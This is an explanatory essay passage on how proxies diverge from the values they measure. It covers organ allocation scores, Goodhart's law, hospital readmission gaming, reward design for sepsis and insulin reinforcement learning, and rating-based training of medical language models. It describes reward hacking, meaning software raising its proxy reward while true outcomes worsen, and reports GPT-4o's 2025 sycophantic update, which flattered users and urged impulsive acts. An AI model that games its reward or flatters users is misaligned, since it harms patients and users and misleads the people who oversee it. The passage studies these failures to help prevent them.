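- an appeals process, to begin immediately
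- a tool for calculating a patient's score

Moving from benefit to need would change the aim of the scheme. Need is how badly off someone would be without a liver, while benefit also depends on how much the liver would help. The reviewers recognised that the risk of death is not a complete measure of need, but they found no well-validated way to measure quality of life for this purpose. PSC Support agreed but still wanted the work to go ahead. It was also concerned that NHSBT had left some agreed adjustments undone for more than five years.

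The review has since finished. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe is a co-author of the study that found the age effect. The difficult part will be turning "need" into a new calculation, because the recommendations list the factors to include but the designers must still decide how much each should count.

### Separate points for separate aims

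The American lung score makes its weights explicit. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the country's allocation rules, introduced it on 9 March 2023 under the name *continuous distribution*. Each candidate receives a Composite Allocation Score for each donor:

score = Σ wₖ × rₖ

Here wₖ is the maximum number of points for aim k, and rₖ is a rating between 0 and 1 for how far the candidate qualifies. The table shows the maximum points from *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* by the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN.

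| Aim | 2023 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over one year on the list) | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival over five years after transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Fair access for people who are hard to match by blood type, antibodies or height | 15 | 14.2 |
| Priority for patients under 18 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Priority for people who have themselves donated an organ | 5 | 4.7 |
| Efficient placement (distance from the donor) | 10 | 15 |

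Some of these aims could not be derived from a survival calculation. Past donors receive points because they donated an organ, whether or not they would live longer than other candidates. The priority for patients under 18 is also an explicit number that critics can dispute, although a candidate's age still affects the two survival ratings through the regression models used to calculate them.

The score gives urgency and survival after transplant 25 points each, but it doesn't treat them equally, because the points for urgency are spread over one year and those for survival over five. If both scales were linear, losing a day of expected survival on the list would change the score five times as much as gaining a day after transplant. The British formula counts the two days equally.

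OPTN's lung committee describes the urgency scale as nonlinear with a base of 25. One such curve is r = (25ˣ − 1) / 24, where r is the share of the points a candidate receives and x rises from 0 to 1 as expected survival shortens. A candidate at x = 0.5 would receive only 17% of the points, or about 4 out of 25, so most of the points go to people very close to death. Someone who argued only about the 25-point weight would miss the choice of curve.

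### Setting the weights

A standard way to obtain weights from a group of people is the *analytic hierarchy process*, in which each person compares two aims at a time. Suppose a nurse considers urgency twice as important as survival after transplant, survival twice as important as efficiency, and urgency six times as important as efficiency. The answers are slightly inconsistent, since the first two imply four times, not six. The method takes the geometric mean of each aim's ratios, counting its ratio to itself as 1:

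- Urgency: (1 × 2 × 6)^(1/3) = 2.29
- Survival: (1/2 × 1 × 2)^(1/3) = 1.00
- Efficiency: (1/6 × 1/2 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.44

Dividing by the total gives weights of 61%, 27% and 12%. An organiser can then average the weights across participants, or report patients' and doctors' weights separately to show where the two groups disagree.

Such an exercise can reveal priorities, but most people would need a simulation to see how a weight of 27% would affect a waiting list. The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) explains that the proposed lung score combined community feedback on priorities with simulated results.

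| Simulated result | Old rules | Proposed score |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the list within a year | 435 | 260 |
| Recipients who died within two years of transplant | 23.38% | 23.44% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient (nautical miles) | 195 | 353 |

The 10% weight for efficiency came partly from these simulations, where it produced the smallest regional differences in transplant rates. That is a good reason to choose 10% if regional equality is the goal. Someone who cared more about flight costs could have chosen a higher figure from the same simulations.

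### Early results and a disputed correction

Transplant rates rose and deaths on the waiting list fell after the change, according to *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the early studies. Some groups remained at a disadvantage, including people with blood type O and those whose antibodies rule out most donors. OPTN had already changed the score in September 2023 to help people with type O. In October 2025, its lung committee planned to help them further by giving blood type more weight, after OPTN (2025) found in simulations that this left total deaths and travel distance stable.

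A different problem overtook that plan. The organisations that recover organs were increasingly offering lungs to people lower down the list, which OPTN calls allocation out of sequence. About 15% of lungs were allocated this way in 2024. One committee member calculated that going through the top 20 candidates could take at least 11 hours, which might lead someone to skip the list. Centres have an hour to answer the first notifications and then half an hour for each candidate.

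HRSA's case for acting was strong in principle. A carefully weighted score doesn't protect candidates if the people placing organs ignore it, and skipped candidates cannot know what rule replaced it. HRSA proposed to fix this by giving more points for being close to the donor, so that fewer distant centres would appear near the top of each list.

The committee tested this by simulation. At the meeting summarised in OPTN (2025), members considered a 15% weight for efficiency together with a steeper penalty for distance. The median number of centres among the first 25 places fell from 16 to 14, and lungs travelled about 100 nautical miles less. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, within the margin of error. Transplant rates might fall a little for the shortest candidates, who already wait longer and are more often women.

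Out-of-sequence offers had also begun to fall without any change to the score. Twelve members voted to leave the weights alone and keep monitoring. When asked which option they would pick if they had to choose one, nine chose the 15% version and three abstained. OPTN (2025) records that three days later the Board adopted the 15% weight as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2.

To make room for the extra 5 points, OPTN multiplied every other weight by 85/90. This kept the other aims in the same proportion to one another, so Neeraj Sinha, who works at an OPTN member institution, argued in a public comment that the rescaling mattered little. But it reduced the weight of each of those aims relative to distance. The next example compares two candidates and, for simplicity, keeps their distance ratings fixed.

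| | Points for everything except distance (2023 weights) | Distance rating | Score with 10% for distance | Score with 15% for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant candidate | 42 | 0.2 | **44.0** | 42.7 |
| Nearby candidate | 35 | 0.8 | 43.0 | **45.1** |

Under the 2023 weights, the distant candidate had to lead by more than 6 points on the other aims to come first. Now the candidate has to lead by more than 9.5 points on the same scale. For a very short patient with type O blood, that could cancel most of the points added for being hard to match.

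Sinha's other argument is more persuasive. He suspects that the 2023 score encourages centres to list and maintain patients who are extremely ill, and that more weight on distance might weaken that incentive. Deaths on the waiting list could rise for a while even if people with lung disease eventually lived longer overall. This is possible, but the committee's simulations were not designed to test it.

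The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026. Directors of lung programmes in California and Washington state asked OPTN to suspend them, partly because of geography. A study of 3,917 candidates, reported by RT Magazine, found that fewer donor lungs were effectively available in the western US than in parts of the Midwest and South. A patient in the West, who already has fewer donors nearby, may therefore also lose points for living far from them. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups had already objected that the committee's own modelling pointed to more deaths among people who are hard to match. LifeLink of Florida, an organ recovery organisation, supported the aim of removing unnecessary barriers to placing organs.

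Public comment closed on 3 July 2026. Under the Board's resolution, the emergency weights expire after twelve months unless the Board adopts or replaces them. HRSA expects the change to reduce out-of-sequence offers but not end them. To judge the result fairly, OPTN would need to compare any fall in these offers with the decline already under way before May, and to look separately at short patients and those with blood type O. A representative of the national transplant registry warned the committee that counting deaths on the waiting list might miss some of the harm, because patients who wait longer may survive to transplant but arrive much sicker.

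### Plans for other organs

OPTN had been preparing similar scores for other organs. In June 2025, its liver reviewers were still discussing how to handle exceptions under continuous distribution, and one member suggested automatic approval for some patients whose liver cancer had responded to treatment (OPTN, 2025). HRSA then told OPTN to pause this work until it had dealt with out-of-sequence allocation (HRSA, *A Year in Review*, 2026). By January 2026, a working group had drafted a definition of an "offer", a faster route for hard-to-place kidneys, and ways to improve compliance.

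The pause is reasonable, because a new liver or kidney score would be hard to evaluate if many organs bypassed it. It also gives OPTN time to decide who may change a weight. For lungs, a public exercise and years of modelling produced the original 10%, and an emergency vote replaced it before the public had commented. OPTN could set limits in advance for a liver score. For example, it could let the Board change any weight by up to 2 points in an emergency and require simulations and public comment for larger changes.

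## How optimisation separates a proxy from its value

A score used to allocate donor lungs may also change which patients transplant centres put on the waiting list. Effects like this can turn a good proxy into a poor one once people or software begin to optimise it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens. A hospital whose measure has failed needs to know which of them is the cause, because the remedies differ. More accurate measurement, for example, reduces noise but does little to stop people gaming the measure.

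### Selecting for noise

Every imperfect measure contains some error, and the cases with the highest scores tend to be those where the error was large and in their favour. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *regressional* Goodhart and consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure. Their simplest model is

proxy = value + error

Suppose a hospital scores patients' need for nursing support, with 0 as the average. Need and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance. If a patient scores 4, need and error add up to 4. Neither is likelier than the other to be the larger part, so each has an expected value of 2. If V is the variance of the value and E the variance of the error, the general formula is

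expected value = score × V / (V + E)

The score is still useful, since a patient who scores 4 probably needs more help than one who scores 2. But a hospital that treats the scores as exact measures of need will expect the patients it chooses to need twice as much help as they do.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, suggests that this is the easiest of the four problems to correct, because Bayes' rule shows how far to shrink each score. Shrinking every score by half leaves the ranking unchanged, but shrinking less accurate scores more can change it. Suppose one patient scores 4 on a single questionnaire and another averages 3 over four questionnaires, which cuts the error variance to a quarter. The first patient's expected need is 2 and the second's is 3 / 1.25 = 2.4, so the second patient should rank higher.

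Developers face the same problem when they choose among models. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Komorowski and colleagues trained 500 versions and kept the one with the best estimated results on patients held back from training. If all 500 had been equally good, and chance had moved each estimate by a standard deviation of 5 points, the version with the best estimate would have looked about 15 points better than it was. They reduced this risk by comparing the lower ends of the confidence intervals, and then tested the chosen version on records from other hospitals.

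El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage also depends on how often very large errors occur. With normally distributed errors, a higher score always means a higher expected value. But suppose typing mistakes add 50 points to one record in a thousand. Nearly everyone at the top of the hospital's list will be there because of a mistake, and their average need will be close to the average for all patients. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law *weak* when optimising the measure further is useless, and *strong* when it does harm.

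### Leaving the range where the proxy works

A proxy may track its value well in ordinary cases but fail at the extremes, where optimisation tends to lead. This is called *extremal* Goodhart. In one clinical example, a specialist kept lowering the A1C of an 82-year-old woman with diabetes until it reached 6%.

Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons why a relationship can fail in this way. One is that someone has simplified it. If lowering A1C from 10% to 7% prevents two complications per 100 patients for each point, a developer might fit a straight line and predict that lowering it from 7% to 5% would prevent four more. The relationship was curved all along, but too slightly to notice between 10% and 7%. The other reason is that the relationship changes at some boundary. A glucose monitor that cannot display readings above 400 gives software the same number for a patient at 420 and a patient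 at 700.

Shrinking the scores does not help here, because the data contain few or no cases from the region where the proxy fails. *Embedded Agency* adds that the change can be sharp, which makes it harder to anticipate than noise. A more cautious remedy is to use only treatments that doctors have already tried. The AI Clinician was restricted to recommending treatments that doctors had often given to similar patients, and its developers discarded any change in a patient's condition that followed a given treatment fewer than five times.

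### Acting on something that does not cause the value

*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone changes the proxy in a way that does not improve the value. Temperature is a fair guide to how serious an infection is. An antibiotic that kills the bacteria lowers the temperature and helps the patient, whereas paracetamol lowers the temperature without treating the infection. After a dose of paracetamol, temperature also becomes a worse guide to the infection. Similarly, the heart drugs in CAST suppressed the extra beats that predicted death but caused more deaths.

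Misleading links between a proxy and an outcome in medical records often arise because the two share a cause. Zhao describes this as a core problem for treatment policies in intensive care, where doctors treat the sickest patients differently for reasons that the records only partly capture. The invented figures below show what can happen with a drug that saves lives.

| | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
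|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| Everyone | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

Suppose a drug lowers the death rate among both severely and mildly ill patients, but doctors give it mainly to the severely ill, so patients who receive it die almost twice as often overall as those who don't. Software trained on these patients' records without data on severity would learn to withhold the drug. More records of the same kind would only increase the software's statistical confidence in this error. Correcting it requires either a measure of severity or a trial that assigns the drug at random.

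### Gaming and the readmission penalties

In the fourth mechanism, *adversarial* Goodhart, people with their own goals respond to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known example is a story from colonial India, in which the British paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

American hospitals have had a similar incentive since 2012, when Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program began to cut payments to those with too many readmissions within 30 days of discharge. The program first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Hospitals seemed to have room to improve. For July 2009 to June 2012, *National Patterns of Risk-Standardized Mortality and Readmission After Hospitalization* reports a median readmission rate of 22.9% after heart failure, with hospitals ranging from 17.1% to 30.7%.

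A hospital can lower its 30-day readmission rate by telephoning patients at home and checking that they have the right drugs. It can also delay admitting returning patients until day 31, or treat them in the emergency department or keep them under observation, neither of which counts as a readmission. A patient who dies at home on day 10 does not count as a readmission either. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points out that competition can select whatever habits score well, even if no one adopts them to raise the score.

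*Unplanned 30-day readmissions, comorbidity and impact on one-year mortality* reports that readmissions fell, but by less than the programme's designers had hoped. The dispute is about whether some patients died as a result.

The evidence of harm mostly concerns heart failure. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* compared deaths in the 30 days after discharge with the number projected from the years before the programme. Among White patients with heart failure, there were about 7 more deaths per 1,000 patients than projected (0.67 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.98). A review, *Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States*, describes a study of 124,287 Medicare records in which heart-failure readmissions fell and deaths rose after the penalties took effect.

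By contrast, *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) found no evidence that announcing or introducing the penalties increased deaths in hospital or after discharge. Deaths after discharge for heart failure were already rising before the programme, so any estimate of harm depends on how researchers extend that earlier trend. Deaths per discharge could also rise if hospitals stopped admitting milder cases, because the remaining patients would be sicker.

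The study of Black and White patients also gives the sceptics some support. Deaths from pneumonia did not rise above the projection in either group, though hospitals faced the same penalties for it. Within the same hospitals, heart-failure readmissions fell by 1.55 points more among Black patients than among White patients. If hospitals had caused deaths by turning people away, Black patients should have had more excess deaths, but their death rate was only 0.30 points above the projection, which could easily be chance (−0.36 to 0.95). This comparison is weak, because the difference between the two groups' excess deaths could also be chance. The penalties may have caused some deaths among heart-failure patients, but the evidence against the penalties is much less certain than the evidence against the drugs in CAST.

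One fix is to count deaths as failures along with readmissions. *Impact on hospital ranking of basing readmission measures on a composite endpoint* tested this on 344,565 admissions to 204 hospitals, using death in hospital or readmission within seven days. The combined measure varied about four times as much between hospitals as readmission alone, so it could change which hospitals rank poorly. It still leaves out patients who die at home, so Medicare would also have to count deaths after discharge to remove the incentive to keep such patients out of hospital.

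### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Training searches for whatever raises the software's reward, so the result can resemble gaming even though software has no income to protect. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward while the intended value stays the same or falls. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when this is impossible.

Let J₁(π) be the total true reward that a policy π can expect, and J₂(π) the total proxy reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

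J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π′ to π improves the proxy but worsens the true outcome. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*. Skalse and colleagues proved that when software may choose any policy, including one that acts partly at random, the proxy and the true reward are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same score and is therefore useless for choosing between them.

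Random policies are the reason the condition is so strict, as three invented ways of treating an infection show.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 0 | 0 |
| Low dose | 6 | 8 |
| High dose | 10 | 10 |
| High dose for a random 70% of patients, no drug for the rest | 7 | 7 |

The proxy ranks the first three policies correctly, so a hospital that could choose only among them would be safe. Once the fourth policy is available, software can switch from it to the low dose, which raises the proxy reward from 7 to 8 but lowers the true reward from 7 to 6. The same problem arises if the proxy gives the low dose any score other than 6, because some random mixture will score between the low dose's true and proxy scores.

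The argument relies on total reward being a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a when the patient is in state s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy produces that combination, with later steps counting for less. Mixing two policies therefore mixes their total rewards in the same proportion. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that randomise afresh at each step. The result also holds if the search is limited to policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or to policies with almost no randomness.

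Skalse and colleagues proved that when only a finite set of policies is permitted, and at least two of them behave differently, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither useless nor equivalent to the true reward. A hospital choosing among five written protocols might therefore have a safe proxy. But to confirm that a proxy is safe, the hospital would need to know how the true reward ranks the protocols, and it would then have little need for a proxy because it could choose from that ranking directly.

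The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. A reward for keeping a promise made to a patient yesterday would not qualify unless the software recorded the promise as part of today's state. The definition also counts a proxy as hackable if it reverses the ranking of even one pair of policies, however small the loss and however unlikely the software is to find it. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Under their theorem, developers can almost never rule out hacking by inspecting the reward alone. They have to limit the available policies or the amount of optimisation, or check the trained policy before using it.

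### What sepsis systems were rewarded for

Sepsis is a common test for treatment policies because doctors must repeatedly decide how much to give of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI Clinician learned from 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston. Its developers sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and treatments into 25 dose combinations, with a new decision every four hours. They used the simple survival reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

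*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a single reward at the end of a sequence of decisions as simpler and less prone to misspecification than rewards based on test results. But when the sequence is long, a single reward gives the software little information about which decision mattered and makes its estimates less stable.

A survival reward also gives every survivor the same score, whether they go home well or never leave a nursing home. Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to maximise survival. That was reasonable given the objective, but it removed the clearest examples of decisions to stop treatment. Training software this way does not reward it for recommending comfort care, even for a patient who has asked for it.

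When Komorowski and colleagues tested the system on 79,073 admissions elsewhere, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Patients had received vasopressors 17% of the time, and the system recommended them 30% of the time. Patients whose doses matched its recommendations had the lowest mortality. On the scale from −100 to 100, the estimated value of the AI Clinician's policy was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' policy.

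The AI Clinician's value of 84.5 looks too high. Rewards lost 1% of their worth with each four-hour step, and the records covered up to 72 hours, so survival after 18 steps was worth about 84 points at the start, and death about −84. In the test hospitals, 16.4% of patients died, so the average for the doctors' treatment should have been about 84 × (0.836 − 0.164) = 56, close to their estimated 56.9. To reach 84.5, the AI Clinician would have had to save almost everyone. The estimate gives most weight to patients whose doctors happened to treat them throughout as the software would have, and it may have relied on a few such patients, most of whom survived.

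The matching doses are also weak evidence, since doctors may have departed from the usual doses when a patient was already doing badly. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) also trained on survival and produced a fluid policy closer to giving no treatment than to what doctors did. That policy may be good medicine, because too much fluid can do harm, but software would also learn it if doctors gave large volumes mainly to dying patients.

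In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter (2019) soon complained that such studies were so complex, and their datasets so large, that researchers had been able to make claims with relatively little oversight. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied with further details of their method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

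### Rewarding test results along the way

Other developers give the software more frequent feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) used two measurements. The SOFA score adds up signs of organ failure from 0 to 24, and lactate in the blood rises when tissues lack oxygen. With the constants that *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) reports, the reward at each step is

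r = −0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

with a further −0.025 if SOFA is above zero and has not changed. The function tanh keeps its result between −1 and 1, so lactate can never add or subtract more than 2 points in one step. At the end, the software receives +15 if the patient survives and −15 if not.

These constants are value judgements, and other researchers have chosen different ones. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same two measurements but weights them differently.

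| Reward | SOFA rises by 1 | Lactate rises by 1 | Death instead of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only (2018) | 0 | 0 | −200 |
| SOFA and lactate (2017) | −0.125 | −1.52 | −30 |
| SOFA and lactate (2022) | −1 | −1.52 | −50 |

The 2017 weights penalise a one-point rise in lactate as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA, which could mean the failure of several organs, while the 2022 weights penalise the same lactate rise as much as a 1.5-point rise in SOFA. (The 2022 version also subtracts 0.1 at every step for each SOFA point the patient has.) Because of this difference alone, two systems trained on the same patients could reasonably recommend different treatments.

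The 2017 developers capped the lactate term because the largest changes were far bigger than typical ones. But the cap means the software can gain points when lactate rises and then returns to its starting level. If lactate jumps by 4 in one step, the software loses 2.0 points. If lactate then falls by 1 in each of the next four steps, the software gains 4 × 1.52 = 6.1 points, which leaves it about 4 points ahead, ignoring the discount for later rewards. Without the cap, the rise and the falls would cancel out. A policy might never find a treatment that produces such swings, but it would be rewarded if it did.

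SOFA is also flawed as a reward because it counts vasopressor treatment as a sign of failing circulation. In the original version, low blood pressure without drugs scores 1 point, while a patient on norepinephrine scores 3 or 4. Stopping the drug can therefore improve the score even as the patient's blood pressure drops. A drop from 4 points to 1 adds 0.375 to the reward under the 2017 weights but 3 under the 2022 weights, enough to offset a rise in lactate.

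*Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tried to avoid choosing reward weights by hand. A separate model predicts the patient's risk of death from current measurements, and the reward is the fall in the log-odds of that risk. A drop from 20% to 10% gives a reward of 0.81. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* objects that the predicted risk depends on how doctors treated the patients in the data. If doctors nearly always rescue patients with a certain dangerous sign, the model will predict a fairly low risk of death for patients who have it, and the policy will lose little reward by causing it.

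Later researchers have not settled on one approach. *TECM* (2025) argues that medicine needs more than a reward for the final outcome. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still builds its sepsis reward on SOFA, with a penalty to discourage unnecessarily aggressive vasopressor use. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) keeps the 2017 formula and subtracts 10 points for breaking sepsis guidelines, a third of the difference in reward between survival and death. This discourages wild recommendations, but also justified exceptions for unusual patients.

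*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) instead learns its objective from clinicians' written accounts by comparing whole courses of treatment. These accounts can include information that SOFA and lactate miss, but they also reflect what the writer thought worth recording.

### Insulin in a simulator

With real patients, researchers rarely know the true reward, so they cannot measure how far a policy has departed from it. A simulator lets them define both the true reward and the proxy. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used one that models people with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, the policy receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and sets the next dose.

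Pan and colleagues trained neural networks to dose insulin, using a proxy reward that measured the risk of dangerous glucose levels. They based the true reward on what treatment would cost a patient with little money, at $1,350 for each emergency visit and $0.32 for each unit of insulin. Larger networks reduced the risk further than smaller ones but used more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall. One emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so the larger networks must have used more than that many extra units for each visit they prevented.

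Many people would not call this a failure, since the patient was safer. It is one only if the patient would rather accept more risk than pay for the insulin. The result is more convincing as part of a pattern, in which five of nine misspecified rewards across four simulated settings, including traffic and epidemic control, led to policies with low true reward. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were still positively correlated, so a developer who checked the correlation would have had little reason to worry.

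Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, swapped the two rewards in the glucose task. Their true reward was a standard measure of the patient's health risk, and their proxy prioritised saving money on insulin. They started from a trusted policy that imitated an insulin controller tuned by specialists. They define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward in the situations the trusted policy encounters, and hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the trusted policy achieves. Avoiding hacking in this sense is easier than meeting the condition for unhackability, because reversals among policies that all do better than the trusted one do not count.

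Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on how much a new policy improves the true reward:

improvement in true reward ≥ (1 / r) × [improvement in proxy − √((1 − r²) × D)]

Both improvements are in standard deviations under the trusted policy, and r is the correlation between the two rewards. D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the two policies differ in how often patient states and treatments occur. Suppose r = 0.8. A policy that raises the proxy by 0.9 with D = 1 must raise the true reward by at least (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.375. A policy that raises the proxy by 1.1 with D = 4 scores higher on the proxy, but its lower bound on the true improvement is (1.1 − 1.2) / 0.8 = −0.125, so it might be worse than the trusted policy.

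Based on the formula, developers could subtract a penalty for D during training. They more often penalise differences in *actions*, meaning the doses that two policies would choose for a patient in the same condition. In the glucose task, a policy that gives only slightly less insulin than the trusted one each time can still let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. A penalty based on the states that the policy reaches captures this drift. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties, and the table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands, with values closer to zero being better.

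| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −599.0 |
| Proxy with the best penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| Proxy with the best penalty on states and actions | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

Optimising the cheap-insulin proxy without a penalty made the health outcome about eight times worse. Penalising actions brought the outcome back to roughly its starting level. Penalising both states and actions produced 86% of the improvement gained by training on the true reward, without giving the software access to that reward.

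The size of the penalty mattered a lot. Laidlaw and colleagues got a true reward of −164 with the smallest penalty they tried for this method and −113 with the largest, both worse than the trusted policy. They picked the best size by measuring the true reward, which a hospital usually can't do. Their theory includes a formula for the size, but it requires the correlation r, and estimating r takes at least some measurements of the true reward.

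Other researchers are building on this work. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts from the same definition of a proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects the proxy and proves that, under its assumptions, a policy optimised for the repaired proxy will do no worse than the trusted policy.

The glucose result is directly relevant to sepsis because the AI Clinician's rule against rare treatments restricts each treatment decision separately. A series of individually common doses could still take a patient into a condition that the records hardly cover. Developers could check for this by comparing the conditions a policy is expected to produce with those that doctors' patients went through, but for real patients they would need a reliable model of how the illness responds to treatment.

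Staying close to current practice has a drawback even when it works. If clinicians currently give some patients too little insulin, a penalty for departing from their practice will also discourage the software from correcting those doses.

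## Training medical language models on ratings and rubrics

Developers of medical language models rarely have recorded outcomes to train on, such as the deaths used to train sepsis software, so they reward answers that people rate highly or that meet a list of criteria.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual sequence. Developers take a model that has already learned from general text and train it on examples of ideal answers. Reinforcement learning then makes answers that score well on one or more reward signals more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimisation, compares each answer with other answers to the same question:

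advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four answers score 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7. The average is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so their advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Training pushes the model towards the fourth answer, whatever made it score higher. If a paragraph of needless advice raised its score, the model learns to add such paragraphs.

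| Reward | What raises it | Clinical value it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| User ratings | The user likes the answer | Nonmaleficence, because people may like advice that harms them later |
| Reward model | The answer resembles those that paid raters preferred | Autonomy, because the raters' average taste replaces the patient's own values |
| Rubric | A grader model finds the listed criteria in the answer | Beneficence, because an answer can meet most criteria and still be wrong about what to do |

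Developers often combine several rewards, and OpenAI notes that their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

### The update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was overly agreeable, or *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

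The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was the company's early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

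Ratings also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. The people who tried the new version in a small trial seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let qualitative concerns block a release even when the trial results are good.

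Such a mistake may affect people who are very ill. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2025 estimate that a million users a week discuss suicidal plans or intentions with ChatGPT.

### Support that a patient may rate badly

Suppose a man with severe health anxiety asks a chatbot every evening whether his headache is a brain tumour. If it reassures him, he feels better, gives it a thumbs-up and returns the next evening, which improves the company's usage figures. A therapist might help him cope with uncertainty instead of reassuring him a tenth time. He might dislike that conversation but be less anxious three months later.

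Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that current training favours this kind of immediate approval over long-term wellbeing. People trust mentors and therapists partly because these advisers are willing to say unwelcome things. The paper cites findings that sycophantic models make users more dependent and less inclined to help others, and that people readily take AI advice but their wellbeing does not improve. It proposes that companies offer at least one mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing. Users would have to choose this mode, because a chatbot that decided when people needed a hard truth could become paternalistic.

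Friction isn't valuable in itself, though, and ratings may not always penalise it. In *PSY-STEP* (2026), general-purpose models caused clients less discomfort than counselling models did, but the clients did not find them more helpful overall. This suggests that ratings of helpfulness could reward some useful friction that ratings of comfort would discourage. The clients were language models, however, so the result is weak evidence of how people in distress would rate either kind of model.

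Developers could also treat patients' preferences and clinical safety as separate objectives. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* does this, using a dataset of 600 therapeutic questions to train for both. Someone must still decide how much safety to give up for a more likeable answer, but the trade-off is at least visible. For the anxious man, the developer would also need to measure his anxiety months later, because a thumbs-up tonight can't show how he will feel then.

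### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

Rubrics are meant to avoid this problem by scoring answers against what doctors think a good answer should contain. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 conversations between a model and either a layperson or a health professional. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, covering accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and whether the answer follows instructions. The conversations include emergencies, questions with important information missing and cases where the evidence is uncertain. A subset called HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 conversations that were difficult even for leading models.

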